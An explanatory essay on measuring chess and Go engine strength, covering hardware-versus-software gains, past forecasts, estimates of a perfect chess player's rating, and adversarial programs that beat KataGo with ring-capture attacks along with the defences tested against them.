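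New software can also run on old machines. Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that Stockfish could reach Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue managed it with a supercomputer. But programmers write engines for the machines they have, and a method that works well on a fast computer may be useless on a slow one. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* therefore proposes running old and new engines on both old and new hardware, with a third engine as a check. Suppose the results looked like this:

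| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2000 | 2300 |
| New engine | 2400 | 2900 |

Together, the new engine and the new computer add 900 points. The new engine adds 400 points on the old computer and 600 on the new one, while the new computer adds 300 points with the old engine and 500 with the new one. Software's share of the total is 44% if we count the engine change first and 67% if we count the computer change first. The 200-point difference comes from combining the two changes, and there is no correct way to divide it between software and hardware.

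### The Deep Thought forecast

In 1990 Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, the strongest chess machine of its day, published a forecast for its successor. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions per second, and its recent results corresponded to a rating of just over 2600. The team expected the new machine to search a billion positions per second and predicted a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record, "if the observed relation between processing speed and playing strength holds". With other improvements, they thought it might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

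We can reproduce the 3400 figure. A billion is about 1,333 times 750,000. Each extra half-move of search takes six times the computation, so this increase is enough for four more. At 200 Elo per half-move, the rating rises by 800, from 2600 to 3400.

Pierre Nolot, a French commentator, asked why the team spoke only of a serious challenge to Kasparov when it forecast a rating of 3400 for its machine. At that rating, he argued, the machine would win about 24 games out of 25 against him. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, passed the question on to an internet discussion group. Feng-hsiung Hsu replied two days later that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it. Kasparov told the team that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

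The successor, Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. The predicted date was five years too early, mainly because of the hardware. According to Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, full-scale work on the new chip began only in 1992, and the first version was ready in 1995. HackerNoon reports that the machine searched 200 million positions per second in 1997, which was still only a fifth of the planned speed. It had been about half as fast in 1996.

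Deep Blue's slower hardware does not explain why its matches against Kasparov were so close. Extending the line only to Deep Blue's actual speeds gives ratings of about 3150 in 1996 and 3220 in 1997. Kasparov's record rating was about 2900 on the forecasters' scale, so Deep Blue should have scored 10 points in the 12 games, but it scored 5.5.

Suppose instead that each doubling yields less than the one before. If the first is worth *g* Elo and each later one is worth *q* times its predecessor, then *n* doublings add

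total gain = *g*(1 − *q*^*n*)/(1 − *q*)

With *g* at 77, the figure from Belle, the forecast changes as follows:

| Each doubling's gain, compared with the last | Rating at a billion positions per second | Expected points in the 12 games |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 3400 | 10.0 |
| 10% less | 3110 | 8.1 |
| 20% less | 2950 | 6.3 |
| 25% less | 2890 | 5.6 |

If each doubling added 10% less than the one before, nearly 300 of the 800 points would disappear, yet the decline would have been hard to notice in Thompson's data. Luck could easily shift a 12-game score by two points, so the matches are strong evidence against the first row but can't distinguish well between the lower ones. Deep Blue also judged positions better than Deep Thought, so speed alone probably contributed even less than the figure in the last row. Part of the error may come from using games between copies of Belle to predict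 results against a human, who could prepare for the machine's weaknesses.

### Predicted and actual dates

Other forecasts gave only a date. Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer to become world champion within four years, according to Compute! (1990). David Levy, a Scottish chess champion who had won two bets against computers, named 1997 as the first year a program would win a match against the world champion. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy recalls that this prediction succeeded and that one he made about Go was much less successful. The table lists these forecasts with others for Go, using AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 as the Go outcome.

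| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought team, chess | 1990 | rating against search speed | perhaps 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Jim Adams, chess | 1990 | not stated | by 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| David Levy, chess | 1980s | brute-force search | 1997 | 1997 | none |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Go | 2007 | chess-style search | about 2017 | 2016 | 1 year too late |
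| David Levy, Go | after 1994 | not stated | about 2035 | 2016 | 19 years too late |
| Rémi Coulom, Go | 2014 | personal guess | about 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling, Go | 2015 | personal judgement | by 2020 | 2016 | none |

Forecasts that missed were too optimistic about chess and too pessimistic about Go. Hsu got the date for Go right but doubted that Monte Carlo search, which judges moves by sampling possible continuations, would play a significant role in beating the best humans. AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks. Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, said he did not like making predictions. Even after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Jonathan Schaeffer told Scientific American that he would bet on the human in the March match, though he thought a program might beat the best players within a year or two.

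Extending the trend in handicap results would have given a better forecast than most of these guesses. Counted in full stones, the handicap that programs needed against professionals fell from 8.5 in 2008 to 3.5 in 2014, or five stones in six years. At that rate, programs would have stopped needing a handicap in 2018, two years later than they did. Games without a handicap lead to a similar estimate. According to Wikipedia, the German amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut, ranked 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone in such a match. On the scale in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Dickhut's rank is three stones below a top professional, which is between three and four years of progress at the same rate.

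The right trend line is easier to choose in hindsight. Progress in Go had been uneven. Grace's records of a prize challenge against young players show that the handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, then did not fall for three years. AlphaGo also relied on a new method that no one could have predicted from earlier results.

Extending the trends past human level predicted engine strength better in chess than in Go, at least for a while. Adding 50 Elo a year to Rybka's 2902 in 2006 gives about 3600 for 2020, when the top engine on the Swedish list had 3558. For 2023 it gives about 3750, compared with an actual 3610. In Go, the trend line on which engines caught up with the best professionals in 2018 would put them seven full stones ahead by July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo won two games out of three with a two-stone handicap. If professionals were right in their old guess that perfect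 play is three stones stronger than they are, the line passed perfect play in 2021.

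## Estimates of how strong a perfect chess player would be

Estimates of a perfect chess player's rating range from about 3200 to almost 25,000. Nobody has a perfect player to test, so each estimate extrapolates from a pattern in imperfect play, and the result depends heavily on which pattern is used.

| Pattern extended | Rating of a perfect player |
|---|---|
| Average error in human moves | 3193 to 3571 |
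| How often humans choose an engine's preferred moves | 3900 to 5400 |
| The score a known player might get against perfection | 3400 to the 3800s |
| Share of games drawn | 3700 to 5237 |
| Gain from deeper search | 6872 |
| Chance of playing perfectly by luck | at most 10,602 or 24,997 |

### Rating players by their moves

A chess professional may play only 50 games in a year, a small sample for a rating, but those games contain about 1,500 decisions. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, and Guy Haworth worked out how to rate players from their decisions instead of their results. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), they took games between players with nearly equal ratings and had the engine Rybka 3 score the available moves in each position. They skipped the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

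They then modelled how likely players of each strength are to choose each move. If a player chooses the engine's favourite move with probability *p*₀, the probability of choosing a move that is *δ* pawns worse is

*p* = *p*₀^*m*, where *m* = e^((*δ*/*s*)^*c*)

The number *s* describes how well the player senses small differences between moves (lower is better), and *c* describes how reliably the player avoids large mistakes (higher is better). The fitted values were 0.080 and 0.513 for players rated 2700, and 0.168 and 0.436 for players rated 1600. In a position with only three legal moves, the model would predict these choices:

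| Move | Player rated 2700 | Player rated 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 68% | 60% |
| 0.1 pawns worse | 31% | 32% |
| 0.5 pawns worse | 0.7% | 8% |

The two players differ mainly in how often they choose the bad move. The model also gives errors less weight when one side is ahead, because human players make larger errors in such positions. Losing half a pawn counts as 0.41 pawns when the position is level but only 0.13 when the player is three pawns ahead.

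To turn this into a rating, Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, fitted *s* and *c* to a player's moves and calculated the average error that a player with those values would make in a fixed set of positions from world championship events. For players in games from 2006 to 2009, the results were:

| Rating | Average error (pawns) |
|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.0572 |
| 2600 | 0.0624 |
| 2500 | 0.0689 |
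| 2400 | 0.0749 |
| 2300 | 0.0843 |
| 2200 | 0.0883 |

A straight line through these points gives

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

Regan calls the result an Intrinsic Performance Rating. The method works well for large samples of human play. In the strongest tournaments up to January 2012, the players' official ratings averaged 2760, and their 51,962 moves gave an intrinsic rating of 2742, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The method can also rate players from before Elo's system. Paul Morphy's 59 most important games, from the 1850s, give a rating of 2344, and José Raúl Capablanca's play at New York in 1927 gives 2936.

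### Why zero error is not perfect play

The formula gives a rating of 3571 for an average error of zero. This estimate extends the line beyond the best human data by nearly twice the range of the data. Even if the relationship is linear, an ordinary fit to the six points in the table puts the rating at zero error anywhere from about 3420 to 3700. A curve on which the error halves every 770 rating points fits the six points equally well but never reaches zero.

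The bigger problem is that the formula counts errors using Rybka 3's own scoring. Rybka was looking 13 half-moves ahead, and Regan and Haworth estimated its strength at that setting as only 2650 to 2700. Since Rybka would make no errors by its own scoring, the formula would rate it 3571, about 900 points too high. A perfect player would get a rating below 3571, because its improvements on Rybka's choices would count as errors.

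DeepMind's program AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 by 64 to 36 in 2017. In comments on *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan describes having other engines score the ten games that DeepMind had released, all of them wins for AlphaZero. AlphaZero played Komodo's first choice 59.5% of the time and Stockfish did so 68.5% of the time, although AlphaZero had the lower average error. When another copy of Stockfish 8 scored the games, the two players' average errors were almost identical. Regan thought ten games were too few to draw conclusions from, but they show that a winner can look less accurate than the loser when judged by how often it plays an engine's first choice.

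Regan has since used much more data and stronger engines, and the estimates have spread out:

| Published | Measure | Rating at a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | average error | 3200 |
| 2016 | average error, adjusted for who is ahead | 3400 |
| 2023 | playing the engine's first choice | 5400 |
| 2023 | playing one of its top three choices | 4000 |
| 2023 | the same, if within half a pawn of the best | 3900 |
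| 2025 | adjusted average error, late 2024 games | 3193 |
| 2025 | the same for January 2025, fitted with a curve | about 3500 |

The 2016 figures come from 2.9 million positions in games by players rated from about 1050 to 2800. Both straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation between rating groups, but their estimates for perfect play differed by 200 points. In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan notes that he could have stopped at the first line and announced a rating of 3200 for perfect play, based on very large data. He asks how often data-driven results have such "hidden arbitrariness". The engines that scored the moves, Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7, already had ratings of about 3340 and 3350 on a CCRL list.

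The estimate of 5400 has the opposite fault, because it treats complete agreement with one engine as perfection. According to *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), top engines agree with each other on only 75–80% of moves at Regan's settings. On the same line, that much agreement corresponds to a rating of 3800 to 4120. This range is more plausible, but it reflects how similar current engines are, and they could all make the same mistakes.

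Changes to human ratings also change the estimate, even if nobody plays any differently. Suppose players rated 1000 make an average error of 0.20 pawns and players rated 2700 make an average error of 0.05. A straight line through those two points reaches zero error at 3267. If the weaker group's rating becomes 1400, as it did when FIDE raised low ratings in March 2024, the line reaches zero at 3133. Regan's estimates from adjusted error fell from about 3400 in 2016 to 3193 for late 2024, but he had also changed the engine and its settings. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, is now refitting the full model to games played since the start of 2025, so its estimate may change again.

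The University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025) state that the engine settings behind the recent estimates correspond to a strength of about 3100 to 3200. Above 3100, according to the notes, the measurements become too noisy to rely on alone, and any estimate needs support from other evidence. They also report an estimate of over 4600 from online blitz games, which Regan lowers to about 3800 to account for the faster play and the website's higher ratings.

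### How often could a champion draw?

Regan checked the figure of 3571 against a different argument. Suppose a player rated 2800, such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest. Kramnik would score half a point in fifty games, or 1%. The perfect player's lead would then be

400 × log10(0.99/0.01) = 798 points

and its rating would be just under 3600. The agreement with 3571 looks impressive, but nobody knows whether Kramnik could draw one game in fifty. One in five would put the limit at about 3180, and one in five hundred at 4000. Stockfish's 910-point lead over the human record on CCRL's blitz list already implies that the best human would draw only about one game in a hundred against it. If that lead is real, Regan's assumption fails against an engine that anyone can download.

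The estimate also depends on the curve used to convert scores into rating gaps. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), Regan argued that if Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player, that player could not be rated above 3500. Two draws in a hundred games is the same 1% score. Anand was rated 2791, so the formula would put the limit at 3589. FIDE's printed table, which Regan probably used, converts a 1% score into a gap of 677 points, which puts the limit at 3468.

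By 2017 Regan was basing the argument on engines, supposing that a slightly randomised version of a champion engine would score at least 10–15% against any opponent. TCEC rated Stockfish at 3226, so the limit for any opponent would be about 3530 to 3610. (Regan described this score as drawing two or three games in twenty, but it would take four to six draws.) CCRL rated the same generation of engines above 3400, so the same assumption would give a limit above 3700.

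Later engines provide a partial test. On CCRL's blitz list, Houdini 6, from about the same time as that Stockfish, is 272 points behind Stockfish 17.1. That gap implies a score of 17% for Houdini, although Stockfish also had twice as many processor cores. An ordinary engine, with no special preparation against Houdini, has therefore lowered a 2017 champion's score most of the way to the supposed minimum. A perfect opponent could presumably lower it further.

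The 2025 seminar notes make the argument more precise by defining a way of playing as "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. They suggest that the best engines, slightly randomised, may already be top-class. A 25% score corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points, so if the engines are top-class, no player could be rated higher than the 3800s. The notes give 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

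Regan's estimated limit rose from about 3600 to the 3800s in thirteen years, while engines improved a great deal. This method always puts the perfect player a chosen distance above the player it starts from. If it had started from Stockfish 17.1's 3792 on CCRL's blitz list, an assumed score of 25% against the perfect player would have given a limit of 3983.

### Extending the draw rate

Frederic Friedel, who co-founded the chess company ChessBase, predicts that no player or program will ever exceed an Elo rating of 4000. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, reasons that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can steer any game to one, so no opponent could gain rating points by beating a player at that level. The argument supports the existence of a ceiling but does not show that it is at 4000, which is Friedel's own estimate. The article's graph of ratings levelling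 off at 4000 is not evidence for that figure, because Friedel asked ChatGPT to draw a curve of that shape.

The number also means little unless it refers to a particular rating list. About two weeks after Friedel's article appeared, Stockfish 18 already had a rating of 4093 on one of CCRL's lists.

Frequent draws keep ratings close together near the top. The blog post *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a hypothetical perfect player that beats an almost perfect one 12–0, with 123,765 draws, which would put it about 0.03 Elo ahead. If ratings converge like this, we might estimate the ceiling by measuring how the draw rate rises with strength and extending the trend to 100%. A reader commenting on Friedel's article recalls doing this around 2010 and getting about 3800, but now thinks 3700 would be closer.

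In *God's Chess Rating* (2021), Jeremy Rutman plotted draw rates for humans and engines together and fitted a straight line, which reaches 100% at a rating of 5237. He offers this as a rough lower bound for a perfect player, since the curve should flatten as it approaches 100%. He also uses the rising draw rate as evidence that chess is a draw with perfect play. If White could force a win, two perfect players would never draw, so draws should become rarer as players improve.

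The estimated rating at which every game would be drawn varies greatly with the data used. On CCRL's blitz list, engines rated near 2600 draw about 25% of their games, and the top six draw 75–90%. If we place those six at about 3750, straight lines through these figures reach 100% between 3900 and 4300. A line through TCEC final results would never reach 100%, because draws there have become rarer. As with Chinook, even a draw rate of 100% would not prove perfect play.

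### Searching to the end of the game

The gain from deeper search suggests a much higher ceiling. In Ferreira's experiment, Houdini gained 66.3 Elo for each extra half-move of search, and he estimated that a search 20 half-moves deep played at 2894. If a typical game lasts 80 half-moves, a program that could search that far would see to the end of it, and its rating would be

2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6872

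The 80 half-moves come from the length of human games. Games between engines last longer, averaging about 128 half-moves in one large collection, and using that number instead gives an estimate of 10,054.

As with the Deep Thought forecast, the answer changes greatly if each extra half-move is worth slightly less than the one before:

| Decline in gain per half-move | Rating at 80 half-moves | Rating at unlimited depth |
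|---|---|---|
| none | 6872 | no limit |
| 2% | 5220 | 6210 |
| 5% | 4160 | 4220 |

A 2% decline per half-move would have been hard to see in Ferreira's data, because the gain would have shrunk by only about a quarter over the 14 half-moves he tested, but it lowers the estimate by 1,650 points. Houdini also skips most lines of play, so it could report a depth of 80 without having examined every reply it would need for perfect play.

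### Playing perfectly by luck

A player who moves at random will occasionally play a perfect game. If we can work out how often, the Elo formula gives a maximum for a perfect player's lead. Suppose a game lasts *n* moves by each side, with *b* legal moves each time, and in the worst case only one of them keeps the draw. The random player holds the draw with a probability of 1/*b*^*n*, and half a point for a draw gives

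expected score = 0.5/*b*^*n*

With 35 legal moves per turn and 40 turns, this is about 9 × 10^−63. The most common version of the estimate rounds it to 5 × 10^−62, which makes the largest possible lead 24,520 points. Adding 477 for the random player gives 24,997. More exact arithmetic gives about 25,300, but the uncertainty in the other inputs is much larger than this difference. The 477 comes from a tournament in which many of the programs were designed to play badly, so it is a poor guide to a random player's rating among humans. Rutman's version assumes about 20 legal moves per turn for 20 turns, which would reduce the lead to about 10,500.

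We can get a lower figure by replacing the random player with one who picks at random from three sensible moves each turn. If one of the three always preserves the draw, this player would draw a 40-move game against the perfect player about once in 10^19 games. This player would surely be weaker than Magnus Carlsen, whose record rating is 2882, so the perfect player's rating could be at most about 10,600.

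Both limits fail if the perfect player can make games last longer. Each extra turn gives the random player another chance to go wrong, which raises the limit by 618 points with 35 legal moves and by 191 with three sensible ones:

| Turns per side | Limit from random moves | Limit from sensible moves |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25,300 | 10,600 |
| 64 | 40,100 | 15,200 |
| 100 | 62,400 | 22,100 |

A perfect player has good reason to prolong a drawn game against such an opponent. The rules eventually end every game, but a game can last thousands of moves. The second limit would be nearly a million at 5,000 turns.

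The version with sensible moves has another weakness. If the only move that saves the game is a bizarre-looking sacrifice, it won't be among the three sensible ones, and the player will lose whenever the perfect player reaches that position. The expected score could then be zero, which would set no limit on the perfect player's rating. The version with random moves avoids this problem because it can play any legal move, but its limit is too high to be useful.

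### Which perfect player?

These methods disagree partly because very different players could count as perfect. One such player might know the true value of every position and pick at random among the moves that preserve it. In a drawn position, it might push a rook's pawn or give away a pawn. It would drift into worse positions until only one move held the draw, and then it would find that move every time. This player could never lose if chess is a draw, but it would seldom give Stockfish difficult positions and might draw almost every game against it.

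A perfect player's rating would depend on its opponents. Suppose it scored 51% against Stockfish 17.1, rated 3792, and 60% against an engine rated 3000, drawing most games against both. If it played each equally often, its rating would be about 3506. Stockfish would be rated nearly 290 points higher despite never beating the perfect player, because Stockfish beats weaker engines much more often.

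A second perfect player could choose, from the moves that keep the draw, the one Stockfish is most likely to answer wrongly. It would make no more mistakes than one that chose among those moves at random, and could win far more games. A third player could exploit Stockfish further by accepting theoretically lost positions when it knew Stockfish would miss the refutation, though it would no longer be playing perfectly. Leela's odds bots show how effective such exploitation can be against humans, since they beat grandmasters from positions that are almost certainly lost.

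Peter Gerdes raised this objection in the comments on *Truth From Zero?*, arguing that a player that knew Stockfish's exact settings could simulate its replies and search for a game the player would win. If Stockfish always played the same way, the player could repeat that game forever. It would then score 100%, and the Elo formula would give it no finite rating.

Regan replied that this is why his argument uses a randomised engine. The engine might, for example, choose at random between two moves with equal scores, so that an opponent cannot rely on one prepared game. His limit is also meant to cover every possible opponent, including those that exploit the engine's weaknesses. This clearly defines the highest possible rating against a particular engine, a measure much like exploitability in poker, but finding the opponent that achieves it may be as hard as solving chess.

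Exploiting play also breaks the Elo system's assumption that expected scores depend only on rating differences. Suppose an exploiting player scores 90% against Stockfish, a rating lead of 382 points, while a perfect player that chooses at random among perfect moves scores 51%, a lead of 7. Under Elo, the exploiting player should then score about 90% against the perfect player. But a perfect player never loses from a drawn position, so the exploiting player can score at most 50%, and no set of ratings can fit all three results.

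### How often could a perfect player beat Stockfish?

If chess is a draw, we can avoid some of this confusion by measuring the perfect player against one engine only. It never loses, so its lead depends entirely on how often it wins. The table uses Stockfish 17.1's rating of 3792 on CCRL's blitz list:

| Games the perfect player wins | Its score | Its lead | Its rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 3792 |
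| 10% | 55% | 35 | 3827 |
| 20% | 60% | 70 | 3862 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 | 3983 |
| 80% | 90% | 382 | 4174 |
| 98% | 99% | 798 | 4590 |

Regan's "top-class" assumption corresponds to the 50% row. The higher estimates imply far worse results for Stockfish, which would draw only about one game in 2,000 against a player rated 5237 and one in 25 million against a player rated 6872. Stockfish draws most of its games from balanced openings against the strongest opponents available, so such results seem believable only for a player that exploits Stockfish's specific weaknesses.

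On this scale, a perfect player measured against Stockfish alone cannot be rated below 3792, which rules out 3193, 3400 and 3571 as they stand. However, Regan's figures are meant for the human scale, where Laskos's rule of thumb would put Stockfish at about 3490. So 3571 could still be right on that scale, but 3193 and 3400 look wrong on both.

Several of the other figures are based on assumptions. Friedel's 4000 is a personal estimate, the limits based on how often a champion could draw depend on a score that nobody has measured, and the limits based on random play depend on how long a game lasts. More games between engines would not settle any of these figures. The estimates from average error, draw rates and search depth use data, and new data have already moved the first two by hundreds of points. But all three also depend on how the trend continues beyond the last measurement.

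A more useful experiment would be to play Stockfish at normal speed against a copy with a thousand times as long to think, from balanced openings. If the slower copy won 20% of the games and drew the rest, it would show that a player could be at least 70 points stronger than the normal version. A perfect player that also set traps should do better still, because two copies of Stockfish misjudge many of the same positions. On present evidence, 3850 to 4200 on CCRL's blitz scale seems a reasonable estimate of such a player's rating, but it relies on a guess that the player would win between about a sixth and four-fifths of its games against Stockfish.

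## Tests that search for an engine's weaknesses

In 2022 researchers trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games but lost to one of the researchers, a novice Go player. KataGo would beat that novice almost every time. Ratings put players in a single order, so they cannot describe these three results. KataGo's results against professionals also did not show that a weak opponent could beat it so easily.

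### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their attacking program much as KataGo trains itself, except that its opponent was always a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its inner workings. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker's results improved.

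The first attacker exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it, even hopeless ones. KataGo lost this way in 99.9% of games, though only when it played with little or no search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

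The researchers then trained a second attacker against the version with that rule. This attacker plays badly from the start, and *Game analysis* describes a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% by move 9. The attacker then sets up a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the attacker surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate often stays above 99% until one move before the capture.

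| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, by the researchers' estimate. Searching about 2,400 times as many cut the attacker's lead from about 620 Elo to 160, or 41 points per doubling. At that rate KataGo would need roughly 160 million positions per move to break even. Ten million already take more than an hour on a good home computer. (With only 50 games, the 72% could easily be anything from 58% to 84%, so this is a very rough figure.)

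### A human copies the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the Go server KGS. He captured the ring in the game he lost too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it nine handicap stones, which by the usual formula are worth about 110 points.

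Pelrine's wins answer an objection raised in the 2023 discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. One commenter argued that if someone could query a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and train a program to beat it, it would be doubtful whether that person had beaten Carlsen. The attacking program did have that kind of access to KataGo, and finding the flaw took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. But once the flaw was known, a person could exploit it in ordinary games against programs the attacking program had never played.

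### Why circular groups cause trouble

A group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are the empty crossings next to it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points, so a natural method is to add up liberties along the group. In a line of twelve stones with one liberty each, the total stops at 12 when it reaches the far end. A ring of twelve such stones has no end, so a count that goes round twice reaches 24. KataGo would then greatly overestimate how safe the ring is.

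Wu said in the 2023 discussion that he was more than 70% confident in this explanation, at least in outline. He had found that editing the position to break the ring usually removes the misjudgement, even when the group inside remains surrounded. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A faulty method would therefore almost always give the right answer, and self-play would do little to correct it.

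Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence inside the network. When they changed one stone to break a ring, a few signals at layer 26 changed sharply, and later training against the attack had a similar effect on them.

### Training against the flaw

Extra training protected KataGo from the original attacker but not from a retrained version. A common reply is that flaws like this are specific and can be trained away, and programmers had already dealt with several others, including the passing trick and a complicated corner sequence called the Flying Dagger. In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo searching 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against a KataGo searching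 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was Wu's, in newer versions of KataGo. For another, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program with a transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the flaw came from passing information between neighbours. Each defence faced attackers trained specifically against it:

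| Version attacked | Attacker | Attacker's wins (positions searched by the defender) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attack, retrained | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring attack, retrained | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | last attacker of the series | 42% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
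| Transformer program | ring attack, retrained | 78% (65,536) |

The results support half of the reply, since defending against a known attack works well and takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and the final version beat every attacker from earlier rounds. But each defence failed against a new attacker, usually one using a different form of the same ring. These variations look alike to a human and are about equally easy to handle.

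In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, Wu explained that the number of different ring positions is enormous. They vary in the size of the ring, the liberties of each group, the state of the group inside, whether other groups are in the fight, and so on. Eight such features with three possibilities each would give 6,561 combinations. KataGo doesn't seem to generalise well from one combination to another, and an attacker needs to find only one that still works.

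The transformer result suggests that passing information between neighbours isn't the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, since training a program only against itself does little to make it explore strategies it doesn't use. The "gift" attack exploits a weakness that doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from taking one back. Wu found that changing the rule didn't change the network's predictions there. This mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring weakness.

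Still, defensive training made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table almost stopped winning when KataGo searched 4,096 positions instead of 512, whereas that much search had hardly affected the original attack. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacks impractical to find, but nobody has yet shown this.

### Where KataGo stands now

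The May 2024 network seems to be the latest version of KataGo with published results against a specially trained attacker, so KataGo's current robustness is uncertain. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The article was published around March 2026, but the podcast it is based on may be a year or two older.

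Changing the network may help more than the first transformer test suggested. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer layers with the usual kind and cut the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they tested their networks on positions from 24 recorded games, and the networks had learned from human games. A retrained attacker might do much better, as retrained attackers did against every defence Tseng and colleagues tried.

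KataGo's own transformer networks came out in mid-2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reported "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but no test against an attacker. According to 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing like an idiot, even after giving them nine stones. He didn't say which version he meant, and he may have been describing games from 2023.

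### Why no ratings fit

Suppose player A scores 90% against B, B scores 90% against C, and C scores 90% against A. This is called non-transitivity, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. A score of 90% corresponds to a lead of 382 Elo points, so the ratings would have to satisfy

A = B + 382, B = C + 382, C = A + 382

Adding the three equations gives 0 = 1,146, so no ratings can satisfy all three. No ratings would fit even if each player scored only 51% against the next, because A would need a higher rating than B, B than C, and C than A.

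Suppose A scores 90% against B, B scores 90% against C, and C scores 90% against A. A rating program will still give all three players ratings. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings will be equal, which predicts a 50% score in matchups that really end 90–10. If A and C never meet, A will be rated 764 points above C, which predicts that A would score 98.8% against C when the true figure is 10%.

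KataGo, the ring attacker and Tony Wang, the novice on the research team, form a real cycle of this kind. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats Wang, and Wang won both his games against the attacker, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. This evidence has a small gap, because the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than Wang's. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have let it win, since it also does badly against some older versions of KataGo.

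Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. That may be true of players who are all trying to play good Go, and it would explain why rating lists usually work. But losses to an attacker that exploits a weakness would barely change an engine's rating. If KataGo scored 50% against its usual opponents and 3% against the attacker, and the attacker made up 1% of its games, KataGo's rating would fall by about three points.

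### Average and worst-case strength

Ratings mostly measure average strength, which is how well a player does against its usual opponents. Worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best able to beat it, which is what exploitability measures in poker. A perfect player alternating colours scores at least 50% against anyone. KataGo, searching 4,096 positions, scored 2.7% against the attacker, so its worst-case score is at least 47 percentage points below a perfect player's. The maximum possible shortfall is 50.

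An engine can be very strong on average but much weaker against an opponent who targets its mistakes, because rare mistakes barely affect an average. If KataGo made a 60-point mistake in one game in a thousand, it would lose an average of only 0.06 more points per game. But an opponent who could cause that mistake in every game would always win.

Tests of worst-case strength can prove that a program has a flaw but not that it has none, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker needed more training or a different starting point. Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask how much computation an attack takes to find, and whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid. All their defended programs made such blunders.

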